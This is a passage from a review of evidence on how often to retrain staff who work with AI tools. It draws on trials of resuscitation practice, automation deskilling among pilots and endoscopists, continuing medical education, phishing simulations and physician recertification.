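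Silva and colleagues describe a trial in which a different Anderson and colleagues assigned 167 people to train every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. The share who performed excellently was 58% among those who trained monthly, 26% at three months, 21% at six and 15% at twelve. Moving from yearly to quarterly training raised the share modestly, and moving from quarterly to monthly more than doubled it.

Silva and colleagues again compared three-month and six-month intervals, this time by assigning medical students to practise resuscitation at one or the other. Both groups finished with a median score of 98%. The researchers suggest that six months may be enough, but their evidence is weak. They designed the trial to detect a large difference, and only 43 students completed it. It lasted six months, so the groups differed by a single session. The students had also typically resuscitated real patients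 two or three times in the previous six months, and they took the final test with the feedback device switched on. The larger trial also found no significant difference between three and six months, but neither trial shows that staff who never resuscitate real patients can safely wait six months.

Monthly training is practical only if it is very short. Bishop and colleagues gave intensive-care nurses two minutes of practice with feedback each month. The share of chest compressions within the target range rose from 29% before any training to 74% after four sessions, but the study had no comparison group. Even practice this short needs to be scheduled. When Chang and colleagues left a manikin available to 920 hospital staff for eight months, to use as often as they liked, few practised more than once in either half of the study. Performance did not improve, and a public leaderboard made no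 difference. Some medical boards take a similar approach to knowledge, with a few questions every quarter.

Better scores in practice sessions do not guarantee better work. Donoghue and colleagues trained 253 hospital staff every three months and also recorded real resuscitations. Training scores rose over the study, but chest compressions on real patients did not get deeper. If an office ran a comparable exercise on its AI assistant, planting one error a month and giving the solution straight afterwards, it would also have to check real files to see whether the work had improved.

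### When a machine does the practising

First-aiders get out of practice because emergencies are rare, but people who work with AI can get out of practice even at daily tasks, because the AI now does them. This affects safety, since a lawyer who no longer reads contracts closely will find it harder to notice what an AI's summary has left out.

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues taught people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without practice. They had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Aviation rules still reflect that difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may fly by sight without passengers, but may fly on instruments only after a break of six months or less.

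Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly every week. They put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, into a simulator and switched off one automatic system after another. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer switched off. Even so, the pilots flew reasonably well by hand. On the approach to the airport area they strayed from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by about 730 feet on average, compared with 1 of 48 when the autopilot was on.

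The pilots struggled when they had to do the thinking that the flight computer normally did. None of them ever practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that the computer had replaced. When they had to do it in the simulator, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warning system.

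About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. How often pilots' minds wandered under automation was associated with how well they did on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep these skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing. That is encouraging for anyone who supervises an AI model, but the study is small. It identifies which skills were weak, but because it has no record of how well the same pilots navigated before they relied on computers, it can't establish how much skill they had lost or how quickly.

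A study of AI in medicine seemed to show a much faster loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

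The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so nobody can be sure that AI caused the fall. The first period ran through the autumn and the second through the winter, and the patients differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences in those reasons. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats such before-and-after results as signals that call for further research.

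Even if AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and they still performed nearly half of their examinations without the system after it arrived. People do not usually lose such a long-held skill in three months while still using it. More plausibly, the doctors searched less actively because they had become used to the system pointing things out. If so, the usual advice to work without the system now and then may not be enough, because these doctors already did so on a regular schedule.

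Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws a similarly reassuring conclusion from a study by Okumura and colleagues.

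The Norwegian trial weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from odds 24% lower to odds 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies also used different measures. The Polish measure counts adenomas of any size, so a doctor who had stopped noticing the smallest growths would do worse on it, but might do just as well as before on the Norwegian one. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform both with AI and without it. Other employers could do this too, by occasionally giving staff a file to work through without the assistant and comparing the results over time.

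### How often to repeat a course: an illustration

None of these studies measured how long people remember facts about AI models, so any retraining interval must rest on assumptions. A simple calculation illustrates what those assumptions imply, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose that staff know everything in a course on the day they finish it and then lose it at a constant rate r. Constant means that the same fraction of whatever is left disappears each month, so after t months a share of e^(−rt) remains. Averaging that share over the T months until the next course gives:

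average usable share = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

The half-life of 6.5 months gives a monthly forgetting rate of 0.693 ÷ 6.5 = 0.107, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If a fact about a particular model stays true for three months on average, the monthly obsolescence rate is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.333. A fact is usable only if the person still remembers it and it is still true. If the two losses are independent, their rates add up to 0.440. With a yearly course, rT is 0.440 × 12 = 5.28, and the average usable share is (1 − 0.005) ÷ 5.28, or about 19%.

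| Assumption | Yearly | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting only | 56% | 74% | 86% | 95% |
| Forgetting, and facts stay true for 12 months on average | 39% | 60% | 76% | 91% |
| Forgetting, and facts stay true for 3 months on average | 19% | 35% | 56% | 81% |
| No forgetting, and facts stay true for 3 months on average | 25% | 43% | 63% | 85% |

The first row applies to durable knowledge, such as the habit of opening a source before relying on it. On average, a yearly course keeps a little over half of this knowledge usable, and a quarterly course keeps 86%. A quarterly course on facts that last three months does only as well as a yearly course on durable knowledge.

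The last row is the most discouraging. Even if staff had perfect memories, a yearly course on short-lived facts would leave only 25% of them usable, against 19% with normal forgetting, so better teaching can recover at most six points. Doubling the half-life of memory to 13 months would raise the 19% to 21%, while doubling the life of the facts to six months would raise it to 29%. Employers can pursue this larger gain by choosing to teach facts that last longer.

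The three-month figure is a guess, because the publication audits don't include one. The true figure surely differs from fact to fact. A bank that keeps the same model and settings for two years under contract might belong near the top of the table, and a team whose supplier changes filters every few weeks would fall below the third row.

The usable share is also lowest just before each course, which a constant rate does not show. If facts last three months, the usable share just before the next course is about 0.5% with yearly courses, 27% with quarterly ones and 64% with monthly ones. For an organisation worried about a rare, serious error, these figures are more useful than the averages, because the error may happen shortly before the next course.

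Forgetting may not follow this curve either. Tatel tried curved lines but settled on a straight one. If people lost half of their knowledge in 6.5 months along a straight line, they would retain an average of 54% over a year, almost the same as in the table, but only 8% at the end, compared with 28% if they lost a constant proportion each month. The results for the Jordanian nurses suggest a steep drop in the first month and little change afterwards. That pattern would also fit the trial in which monthly practice did far better than all the longer intervals. If judgement about AI fades in the same way, the table overstates how well quarterly training works compared with monthly training.

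Repetition probably slows forgetting as well. First-aiders who had renewed their certificate at least once scored better on the written exam than those who had taken the course only once. The formula treats the tenth course like the first, so the yearly figure for durable knowledge may be too low for long-serving staff. Repetition doesn't help in this way with perishable facts, because each course has to teach new ones. The formula also assumes that everything in the course is true on the day it is taught, which is doubtful given the age of published findings. If a fifth of the facts were already out of date, every figure in the table would shrink by a fifth, and monthly training on three-month facts would yield 65% instead of 81%.

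A constant rate is least realistic for obsolescence, because many facts become false at once when the model changes. If the model changes a week after the yearly course, staff work with the old rules for 51 weeks. Under the assumptions of the third row, holding the same four sessions a year on the days the model changes, rather than on fixed dates, would raise the average from 56% to about 76%.

Finally, the formula counts forgetting a fact and remembering one that is no longer true as the same loss. But an analyst who has forgotten the assistant's error rate may look it up, while one who clearly remembers last year's rate has no reason to check.

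## Randomised trials of training and feedback in medicine and computer security

Even staff who remember a correct rule may not follow it. Researchers have run randomised trials with thousands of doctors, nurses and office workers to find out whether training changes what people do at work. They recorded behaviour, such as which drug a doctor prescribed or whether an accountant clicked on a link in a fake email. In medicine, the typical gain is a few percentage points. In computer security, where attackers keep changing their methods, the gains have been smaller, and in one large trial the trained group did worse than the group without training.

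### Five ways to change professional practice

The most familiar format is the educational meeting, such as a course, seminar, lecture or workshop. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) covers 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. On average, meetings raised the share of decisions that followed the desired practice by 6.8 percentage points.

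In audit and feedback, someone measures what a professional does, compares it with a standard or with colleagues' work, and reports the result back. A family doctor might learn that she prescribes antibiotics to half of her patients with sore throats, while the most careful doctors in her district prescribe them to a fifth. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, first published in 2025 and reissued in 2026, covers 292 trials, with an average gain of 6.2 points.

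In educational outreach, a trained person visits professionals at their workplace to talk about changing a specific practice. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) covers 69 trials and reports a median gain of 5.6 points.

Printed materials and reminders need no teacher. Printed materials such as guidelines and journal articles produced a median gain of about 4 points in randomised trials. Computer reminders appear on the screen while the doctor is deciding, and may show, for example, the best antibiotic dose for a child's ear infection. Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* (2009) reports a median gain of 4.2 points from 28 studies. Reminders that staff wrote out and delivered on paper had a median gain of 8.5 points, though they were tested in different trials.

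The table shows gains in percentage points over no intervention, using only the studies in each review that counted how often professionals followed the desired practice.

| Format | Studies in the review | Median gain | Middle half of results | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational meetings | 215 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 | 6.8 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Educational outreach | 69 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | not given |
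| Printed materials | 84 (32 randomised) | 4 | 1 to 9 | not given |
| On-screen reminders | 28 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 | not given |

The means are higher than the medians mainly because a minority of trials reported very large improvements. If five courses produce gains of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 28 points, the median is 4 and the mean is 8. For audit and feedback, the reviewers also weighted the results differently. They took the median from 558 outcomes in 177 trials, but for the mean they gave larger trials more weight and adjusted for trials that reported several outcomes. An employer planning a single course should expect a result closer to the median.

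The difference is greatest for patients' health. Meetings improved it by 3.3 points on average, but the median improvement was 0.1 points, so patients gained little or nothing in half of the comparisons.

Cochrane gives a 95% interval of 6.62 to 6.97 points for the mean effect of meetings on practice. It looks precise, but it describes the average of all the trials, not what one course will achieve. It is probably too narrow even for the average. As a rough check, suppose the results follow a bell curve. A middle half 12.7 points wide then implies a standard deviation of about 9.4 points, and the plain average of the 65 comparisons would have this margin of error:

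1.96 × 9.4 ÷ √65 ≈ 2.3 points

On that reckoning, the true average for courses of this kind could lie anywhere between about 4.5 and 9 points.

Each row of the table comes from different trials, with different professionals, habits and starting points, so the table can't be used to rank the formats or to conclude that outreach works best. Feedback had larger effects where performance was poor to begin with, so a format that researchers tested on poor performers would look better than it is. The formats also overlap. More than half of the study arms in the feedback review included some teaching, and an outreach visitor may bring figures on the doctor's own prescribing.

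Trials that compare two formats directly are more reliable, but there are few of them. In eight such trials, outreach seemed slightly better than the alternative, usually audit and feedback. In six others, meetings did better than alternatives such as text messages or fees by an average of 10 points, though Cochrane rates that result as low-certainty. An employer would do better to choose a format by its cost and the problem at hand than by its place in the table.

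### What six points means in 1,000 decisions

Suppose that an AI assistant writes 1,000 patient summaries and 50 of them contain a serious error. Doctors check 60% of the summaries against the records, and a check always reveals the error, so they catch 30 errors and miss 20. If a course raises the rate of checking by 6 percentage points, they check 60 more summaries and miss 17 errors instead of 20.

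If the course achieved the median gain for meetings, 4 points, the doctors would catch two more errors. They would catch no extra errors if its gain matched the lower quartile in the table, and six or seven more if it matched the upper quartile.

Whether this is worth the money depends mostly on the number of summaries. A hospital group that produces 100,000 a year would catch 300 more errors, some of which could have killed someone. Cochrane's outreach reviewers argue that a small change in prescribing may matter when it affects hundreds of patients. But the group would still miss 1,700 errors. Replacing the assistant with one that makes half as many errors would reduce the number missed from 2,000 to 1,000, if doctors kept checking as often as before.

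### Lectures and interactive teaching

Many trainers believe that discussion, role play and practice cases change people's behaviour, and that lectures hardly change it. *Effects of continuing medical education on improving physician clinical care* (Bloom, 2005), an influential source for this view, compared the conclusions of 26 systematic reviews. Lectures and printed information mostly had little or no effect on what doctors did, while interactive methods mostly had moderate or large effects. Bloom concluded that the best methods were already known but that most educators were using the worst ones.

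The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The interactive techniques that Bloom names as most effective are audit and feedback, outreach visits and reminders. A reminder on a doctor's screen has little in common with a workshop, so its success is no reason to replace a lecture with role play. Bloom rated interactive classes separately and gave them a good rating, but several of the 26 reviews drew on the same trials, so they are not 26 independent pieces of evidence.

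One of those reviews reported an effect size of 0.34 for lectures (95% interval −0.27 to 0.97) and 0.67 for interactive and mixed teaching (0.01 to 1.45). Only the result for interactive and mixed teaching is statistically significant, and its interval barely excludes zero. The two intervals mostly overlap, so these figures do not establish that interactive teaching works better than lectures.

Later authors have repeated the conclusion, which makes it look better supported. *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a 2023 review, reports that lectures and conferences alone have very little impact, and illustrates this with a table adapted from Bloom in a 2016 article. There is some separate support. According to *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, Mansouri and Lockyer pooled 31 studies in 2007 and found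 larger effects when teaching was interactive, used several methods and involved a small group from one discipline.

Cochrane's results are different. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2009), the previous edition of the review, reported a median gain of 13.6 points for meetings that mixed lectures with interactive parts, 6.9 for lectures alone and 3.0 for purely interactive meetings. For the 2021 edition, the reviewers found only three trials, with 370 professionals in total, that directly compared interactive meetings with lectures and measured how often people followed the desired practice. They rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. Across all the trials, lectures were associated with larger gains than interactive teaching.

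That does not prove that lectures are better, because researchers chose which method each trial used rather than assigning it at random. They may choose a lecture when the lesson is simple, such as prescribing a cheaper drug, and a workshop when it is hard, such as talking to patients about depression. The lecture trials would then show larger gains even if both methods taught equally well. This is plausible because the same exploratory analysis found that gains also tended to be larger for simple behaviours and where professionals had been performing poorly.

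Some of the review's findings may also be due to chance. The reviewers examined 22 characteristics that might explain why some meetings worked better than others, and even if none of them mattered, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The reviewers call for new trials that compare different types of teaching. Until someone runs them, a bank has no strong reason to pay more for a workshop than for a lecture on the same material. A lecture or a short message may well be enough to tell staff that a new model gives an answer in cases where the old one would have replied "I don't know". Learning to spot a subtle error in a loan summary probably takes practice on real examples, though this is a judgement about the task rather than a result of these trials.

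### What goes with better feedback

The gains from audit and feedback vary so much that the design of the feedback probably matters. Cochrane's reviewers found larger effects when the figures described the individual's own practice rather than a team's, and when they compared it with a benchmark or top performers. Effects were also larger when a respected colleague the recipient already knew was involved, when feedback was given in conversation as well as in writing, and when it came with a specific action plan.

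Comparing recipients with the average of all their colleagues made no clear difference, possibly because about half of them learn they are already above average and see no need to change. The number of things measured made no clear difference either.

Repeated feedback had smaller effects than feedback given once, which surprised the reviewers. People may stop reading a report that arrives every month, or researchers may plan repeated feedback for stubborn habits that would change little in any case. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of lectures and workshops. The finding on repetition is therefore a poor reason to send feedback only once, especially as one randomised trial of resuscitation training found that staff who practised monthly did far better than those who practised less often. Trials that directly compared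 feedback designs support two of the recommendations, which are to compare people with their peers and to help them identify and act on the most important problems.

A bank could apply this by giving each analyst a short sheet. It would show the share of AI-supplied figures for which the analyst opened the source, the same share for the most careful tenth of colleagues, and one change to make. A colleague the analyst trusts could go through the sheet with them in person. The bank would need a record of which sources each analyst opened and a standard that suits the current model.

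Practitioners sometimes need to learn to do less of something, such as pasting an AI assistant's answer into a report unread. Feedback can help with this too. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* pooled 56 trials and found that feedback reduced the volume of antibiotics prescribed by 11% and unnecessary new prescriptions by 23%. The evidence on other kinds of unnecessary care is less certain. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies and found that feedback lowered the odds of unnecessary care by 18% (odds ratio 0.82). But the predicted range for the odds ratio in a new study was 0.48 to 1.40, or from 52% lower odds to 40% higher odds.

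In the trials of meetings that Cochrane reviewed, gains tended to be larger when the meetings aimed to increase a behaviour than when they aimed to reduce one. This is another comparison between trials, but acting on it takes little effort. For example, "open the source for every figure" may be easier to teach than "rely on the assistant less", and it is certainly easier to audit.

### Why company training appears to work better

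Research on training in companies and other organisations looks much more encouraging. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, combined 397 results from studies published between 1960 and 2000. Training improved behaviour on the job by 0.62 standard deviations, an estimate based on 122 results. The medical trials of audit and feedback give an odds ratio of 1.47 in favour of the desired practice, which a standard formula converts to the same scale:

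effect size ≈ ln(1.47) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.21

The measured effect of company training is about three times as large as that of feedback to doctors, but much of the gap probably comes from how researchers designed the studies. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies that only compared one group before and after training, but their criteria do not require random assignment. If managers send their keenest employees on a course, those employees may do better afterwards whatever the course teaches. Nearly all the results also came from journals, which are more likely to publish successes than failures.

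How researchers measured behaviour also matters. In many of the company studies, supervisors rated the employees, and supervisors who know who took the course may see improvement because they expect it. Cochrane's reviewers included only feedback trials that measured practice objectively, for example from prescription records. The participants also differed. A new employee learning to operate a machine has more room to improve than a doctor who already follows a guideline most of the time.

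On average, training improved test results by 0.63 standard deviations and behaviour by almost exactly as much. Most studies measured only one of the two, so the similar averages don't show that people use nearly everything they learn. In 17 results from studies that measured both, the effect was 0.66 on tests and 0.44 on the job. In five more, from studies that also measured benefits to the organisation, it fell from 2.20 to 0.63. Arthur and colleagues point out that trainees may have no opportunity to apply what they learned, or no support from the people around them.

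Many employers don't measure what trainees learn or how they behave afterwards. In a 2002 American industry survey, 78% of organisations asked trainees whether they had liked the course, but only 32% measured what they had learned.

Lectures also did well in the company studies. Those that taught mental skills improved behaviour at work by 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 for lectures combined with discussion. These are again averages from different studies, so they do not settle the dispute, but they are strong evidence against the belief that lectures achieve nothing.

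### Phishing emails

Training against phishing resembles training on AI more closely than most medical education does. In phishing, attackers send emails that look like messages from, say, a delivery firm or the employer's IT department, to get the reader to click a link, open an attachment or type in a password. They keep writing new messages, so staff have to recognise examples they have never seen.

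Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and immediately show anyone who falls for one a page explaining the mistake. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them saw a training page if they entered a password or enabled a malicious attachment, and the other half did not. The page showed the clues they had missed and included general advice, a video and quizzes.

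The group with training clicked on 3,593 fake emails and the group without it on 3,087. Since the groups were almost the same size, these are about 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails sent. The gap was slightly larger for dangerous actions such as entering a password, at about 4.6% against 3.7%. Most of the gap came from people who fell for fake emails repeatedly, as one would expect if the page itself did harm. At least two emails were clicked on by 801 people in the group with training and 647 in the other group.

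Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees. Of those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. A false sense of security is a plausible explanation but weakly supported, because only 151 people completed the questionnaire and not all of them had seen the page. The trial also tested only voluntary training, which people could close without reading.

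The same trial tested warnings, which worked much better. A third of the employees received the fake emails with no warning and clicked on about 10.1% of them. Another third saw a short note at the top that the message looked suspicious, and clicked on about 3.6%. For the final third, the note also listed the reasons, and they clicked on about 3.3%, which was not significantly lower. But the company put these experimental warnings only on its fake emails, so an employee who noticed this could treat every warning as proof that the email was fake. In ordinary use, warnings would also appear on harmless messages, and people would probably heed them less. An AI product that attached a warning to its doubtful answers would have the same problem, because some of those answers would be right.

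The company had also added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about a tenth of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. The company could then protect everyone else, including people who would never have recognised the email as an attack.

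### A larger trial in a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The health system randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023, they received fake phishing emails drawn from a set of ten. Members of the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error message. Members of the other four groups who clicked saw a training page, which was either a fixed text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

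The average failure rate across the ten emails was 13.8% in the control group and between 11.9% and 12.2% in the four groups with training. The 1.7-point difference is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a problem with their login account, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had failed at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

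Differences between emails can also mislead an employer that has no control group. If it sent the vacation message in January and the login message in June, its failure rate would drop by 29 points even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues think this may explain why some earlier studies reported large benefits from training. An employer that tests its staff by planting errors in AI output would face the same problem, because the scores would depend on how well it hid the errors.

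Ho and colleagues give two main reasons for the small effect. First, embedded training reaches only people who fail an exercise, typically about a tenth of recipients. Someone who ignores a simulated phishing email about a parking fine in March gets no training and may still click on one about vacation policy in April. Second, few people who reach the training page finish the training. More than half of visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24%. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, which helps explain why such studies found larger benefits.

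Longer training is not necessarily the solution. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who saw one but did not finish it. People who completed a fixed page did no better than those who did not, and each additional fixed page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Ho and colleagues conclude that interactive training may teach something useful. They acknowledge that people who finish training may simply be more careful, but doubt that this fully explains the result, because finishing a fixed page showed no similar benefit.

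That argument is not decisive, because people had to answer every question to finish an interactive exercise, so those who finished were probably more motivated than those who scrolled to the bottom of a fixed page. Comparing the groups as randomly assigned is fairer and shows almost no difference. The two interactive groups failed 12.0% of the time on average, and the two fixed-page groups 12.1%. But so few people finished the exercises that even a real benefit to them would hardly change the average of the whole group, so the trial leaves open whether interactive training would work if everyone completed it.

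Advice about the specific email did no better overall than general advice. An explanation of one fake parking fine apparently did not help people much with the next, quite different message, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI training current by showing staff the latest error. But most people hardly looked at the page, so the trial is a poor test of how well they could have applied its advice.

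Every employee also had to take a yearly online security course, which dealt at length with phishing. The course fell due on different dates for different people, so some had finished it days before a fake email arrived and others more than a year before. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to fail, although they should have been if the course helped and its effect wore off. The odds of failing were multiplied by 0.998 for every 30 days since the course (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000).

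This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because everyone had taken the course. The flat line could mean that the yearly course had little effect on clicking, or that everyone learned the lesson once and never forgot it. The first is more likely, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people did better on security quizzes straight after training but lost the gain within one to five months.

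Other trials also found small effects or none. An earlier randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues, with three rounds of fake emails, found no significant difference between staff with and without training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the training produced any benefit. According to Ho and colleagues, it found a small improvement, but people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. Making the training compulsory or offering rewards did not improve the results. The benefit may therefore come mostly from a reminder that phishing exists, which can be as short as one sentence.

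Ho and colleagues advise organisations with limited money to consider technical protection before more training. A password manager, for example, fills in a password only on the site it belongs to, so it will not fill one in on a fake site even if the employee has forgotten the course and no course has covered that kind of email.

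## Cohort studies and natural experiments on professional recertification

Employees in those phishing trials usually lost nothing if they closed the training without reading it. Recertification, by contrast, requires professionals to show at intervals that they are still competent, and those who fail can lose a credential that employers look for. American medicine has used recertification for decades, and an organisation could set up a similar scheme for the safe use of AI. The medical boards that run recertification believe it protects patients, but many doctors consider it a waste of time.

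### From lifetime certificates to quarterly questions

American doctors need a licence to practise, but certification in a specialty is voluntary. Most hospitals still ask for it, and 24 boards certify nearly a million doctors. *A Narrative Review of the Development and Outcomes* (2024), a history from the boards' umbrella body, the American Board of Medical Specialties, describes how the system changed. Certificates originally lasted for life. The family-medicine board introduced recertification in 1968, and other boards gradually followed.

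The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists, the doctors who treat general illness in adults. In 1990 it stopped issuing lifetime certificates. Internists who already had one kept it, but those certified later had to recertify every ten years. In 2000 the boards widened the requirement and named it maintenance of certification. Besides passing the examination, doctors now had to show continued learning, professional conduct and efforts to improve care.

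Many doctors found the ten-year examination costly and remote from their practice, according to the boards' guidelines in *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025). Others thought that testing once every ten years was too infrequent to identify doctors who had fallen behind. In 2014 the anaesthesiology board began sending out a few questions at a time, with an explanation after each answer. The boards call this longitudinal assessment, and 18 of them now offer it. The family-medicine board made it the basis of a new five-year cycle in January 2025, according to LAFP, an association of family doctors.

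*Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes ABIM's version, which began in 2022. Doctors answer 30 questions online every quarter, or 600 over five years. They may consult websites and AI tools, but not another person. They state how confident they are in each answer, then immediately see the correct answer, with an explanation and references. From the second year, a quarterly report compares them with other doctors and shows their weak topics. After five years they pass or fail. The radiology board also uses spaced practice, in which a doctor who gets a question wrong receives a similar one at least three weeks later.

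In the summer of 2026, ABIM's *News and Notes* reported more than 92,000 participants in the new format, and 85% of the doctors due for assessment that year had chosen it over the ten-year examination.

### Detecting competence and producing it

Recertification could detect competence without producing it, just as an eye test identifies drivers who see badly without improving their sight. Researchers can show that an examination detects competence only if they find that doctors with high scores treat their patients better. To show that the requirement produces competence, they have to compare doctors who must recertify with similar doctors who don't have to.

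ABIM's decision to exempt older internists made that comparison possible. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who never had to. The groups had trained only two years apart. Their patients in the study were about 154,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The researchers counted how often these patients were hospitalized for conditions that good outpatient care can often control.

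Before the requirement took effect, there were 37.9 such admissions a year per 1,000 patients of the 1991 group and 37.0 per 1,000 patients of the exempt group. Afterwards there were 61.8 and 61.4. Admissions presumably rose in both groups because the patients were getting older, so the effect of the requirement is the difference between the two rises:

(61.8 − 37.9) − (61.4 − 37.0) = 23.9 − 24.4 = −0.5 admissions per 1,000 patients

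The modelled difference was 0.1 preventable admissions per 1,000 patients (95% interval −1.7 to 1.9), so the requirement had no detectable effect. At the favourable end of the interval, it would have prevented 1.7 admissions per 1,000 patients, or about 3%. This rules out a large benefit but not a small one, such as the median gain of one patient in 1,000 in Cochrane's trials of educational meetings.

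Costs did differ, with annual spending per patient growing by $167 less in the group that had to recertify (95% interval $63.50 to $270.50), a saving of about 2.5%. ABMS attributes the saving mostly to more efficient testing and patient management, and calculates that it could amount to billions of dollars a year. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is one result from one pair of cohorts, under a version of the programme that the boards have since replaced. That is reason to repeat the comparison, but not enough evidence for a national estimate.

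In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, also published in 2014, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared the everyday care provided by 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime certificates at four hospitals for military veterans. They found no significant difference on ten measures, such as blood pressure control and the use of aspirin after a heart attack.

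With so few doctors, some of the estimates are very imprecise. The interval for aspirin runs from 42% lower odds to 68% higher odds. Hayes and colleagues also adjusted for years since certification, but nearly every internist certified before 1990 has a lifetime certificate and nearly every later one does not, so the model can hardly separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of being older. The comparison of 1989 with 1991 largely avoids this problem.

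### Sanctions against anaesthesiologists

The anaesthesiology board stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 2000. According to state licensing authorities' records, 3.8% of the 15,486 anaesthesiologists certified between 1994 and 2005 had lost their licence or received a similar sanction by the end of 2016. The rate was 15% higher among those with lifetime certificates than among those who had to recertify, but the 95% interval ran from 5% lower to 39% higher, so the requirement made no clear difference here either.

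However, about a tenth of doctors with lifetime certificates recertified voluntarily, and their rate of sanctions was 40% lower than that of doctors who were required to recertify. Among those required to, 90% completed all the requirements within ten years. An estimated 2.0% of the doctors who finished on time received a sanction within 15 years of certification, compared with 8.5% of those who did not.

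Doctors who keep up their certification are much less likely to face discipline, but what they learned for the examination does not seem to be the reason. Among doctors who did not finish on time, 9.0% of the 67 who had passed the examination but missed some other requirement received a sanction, compared with 8.1% of the 521 who had failed the examination or never taken it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who meet a board's deadlines also tend to follow other rules. The same explanation could apply if an employer found fewer AI incidents among staff who had volunteered for a certificate.

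### High scorers and their patients

The evidence that examinations detect competence is stronger. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (June 2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who had started on the quarterly questions. The researchers compared the doctors' first-year scores with the outcomes of more than 260,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. That is 8% lower, which implies roughly 47 deaths per 1,000 against 51. The top quarter also had 3.1 fewer readmissions per 1,000. The researchers compared doctors working in the same hospital, so better hospitals don't explain the difference.

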